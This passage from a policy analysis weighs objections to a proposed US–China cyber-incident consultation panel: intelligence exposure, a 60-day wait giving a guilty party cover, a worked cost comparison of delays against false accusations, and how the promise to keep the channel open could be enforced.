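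Even a question can reveal intelligence capabilities. If Washington asked Beijing to check a 3.14 a.m. login on a particular server, Chinese officials would learn that someone could monitor that server. American agencies might therefore prefer not to ask, and no rule about the panel would change that.

### Would it give the guilty side time and cover?

A guilty government could use the 60 days to destroy evidence, prepare a cover story and continue the attack while calling for patience. It could also use its seats on the panel to learn how investigators had caught it.

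The 60-day wait would usually give a guilty party little extra time, because investigations are slow anyway. Preserving logs early would make them harder to tamper with. Victims could block the attacker and share indicators of compromise from the first hour, and the waiting rule would lapse if the attack continued. After 60 days, the accuser could publish its evidence and list the requests the other side had refused.

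One can also compare the harm from waiting with the harm from false accusations. As a made-up example, suppose a government would be wrong in four of 20 accusations if it made them immediately, but in only one of 20 if it waited. Waiting would prevent three false accusations and delay 16 correct ones, so it is worthwhile if a false accusation does more harm than about five delays. That seems likely if the incident is over, but unlikely if a hostile agency still has access to the power grid.

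This does not answer the objection when the attacker is a careful state. It could delete its logs before sending any notice, or use an open-weight model that left no logs with the developer. It could then cooperate fully with a panel that would have no logs to examine.

### Who would enforce the promise not to suspend?

No court or stronger power could punish the United States or China for suspending the talks. All UN members endorsed norms for behaviour in cyberspace in 2021, but CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* concluded that agreement on norms was not enough by itself.

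The most persuasive reply is to ask little of each government while making the channel useful. Each would promise only to staff its end and read what arrives, which is a small commitment even in a crisis. If one side broke the promise, the other could still send warnings. Elmgren and Koh want regular exchanges between emergencies, and officials who had received a dozen useful warnings could cite them as a reason to keep the channel open. An American legal adviser made a similar argument in 1980, when the US Navy wanted to postpone its review with the Soviets.

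This might be enough after an embarrassing accident, but it is unlikely to be enough after deaths, when a president or party leader wants to be seen to act, or when one side thinks the channel mainly helps the other. The written promise also would not cover cases where one side simply doesn't answer. Elmgren and Koh note that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the 1999 embassy bombing and the 2001 collision near Hainan.
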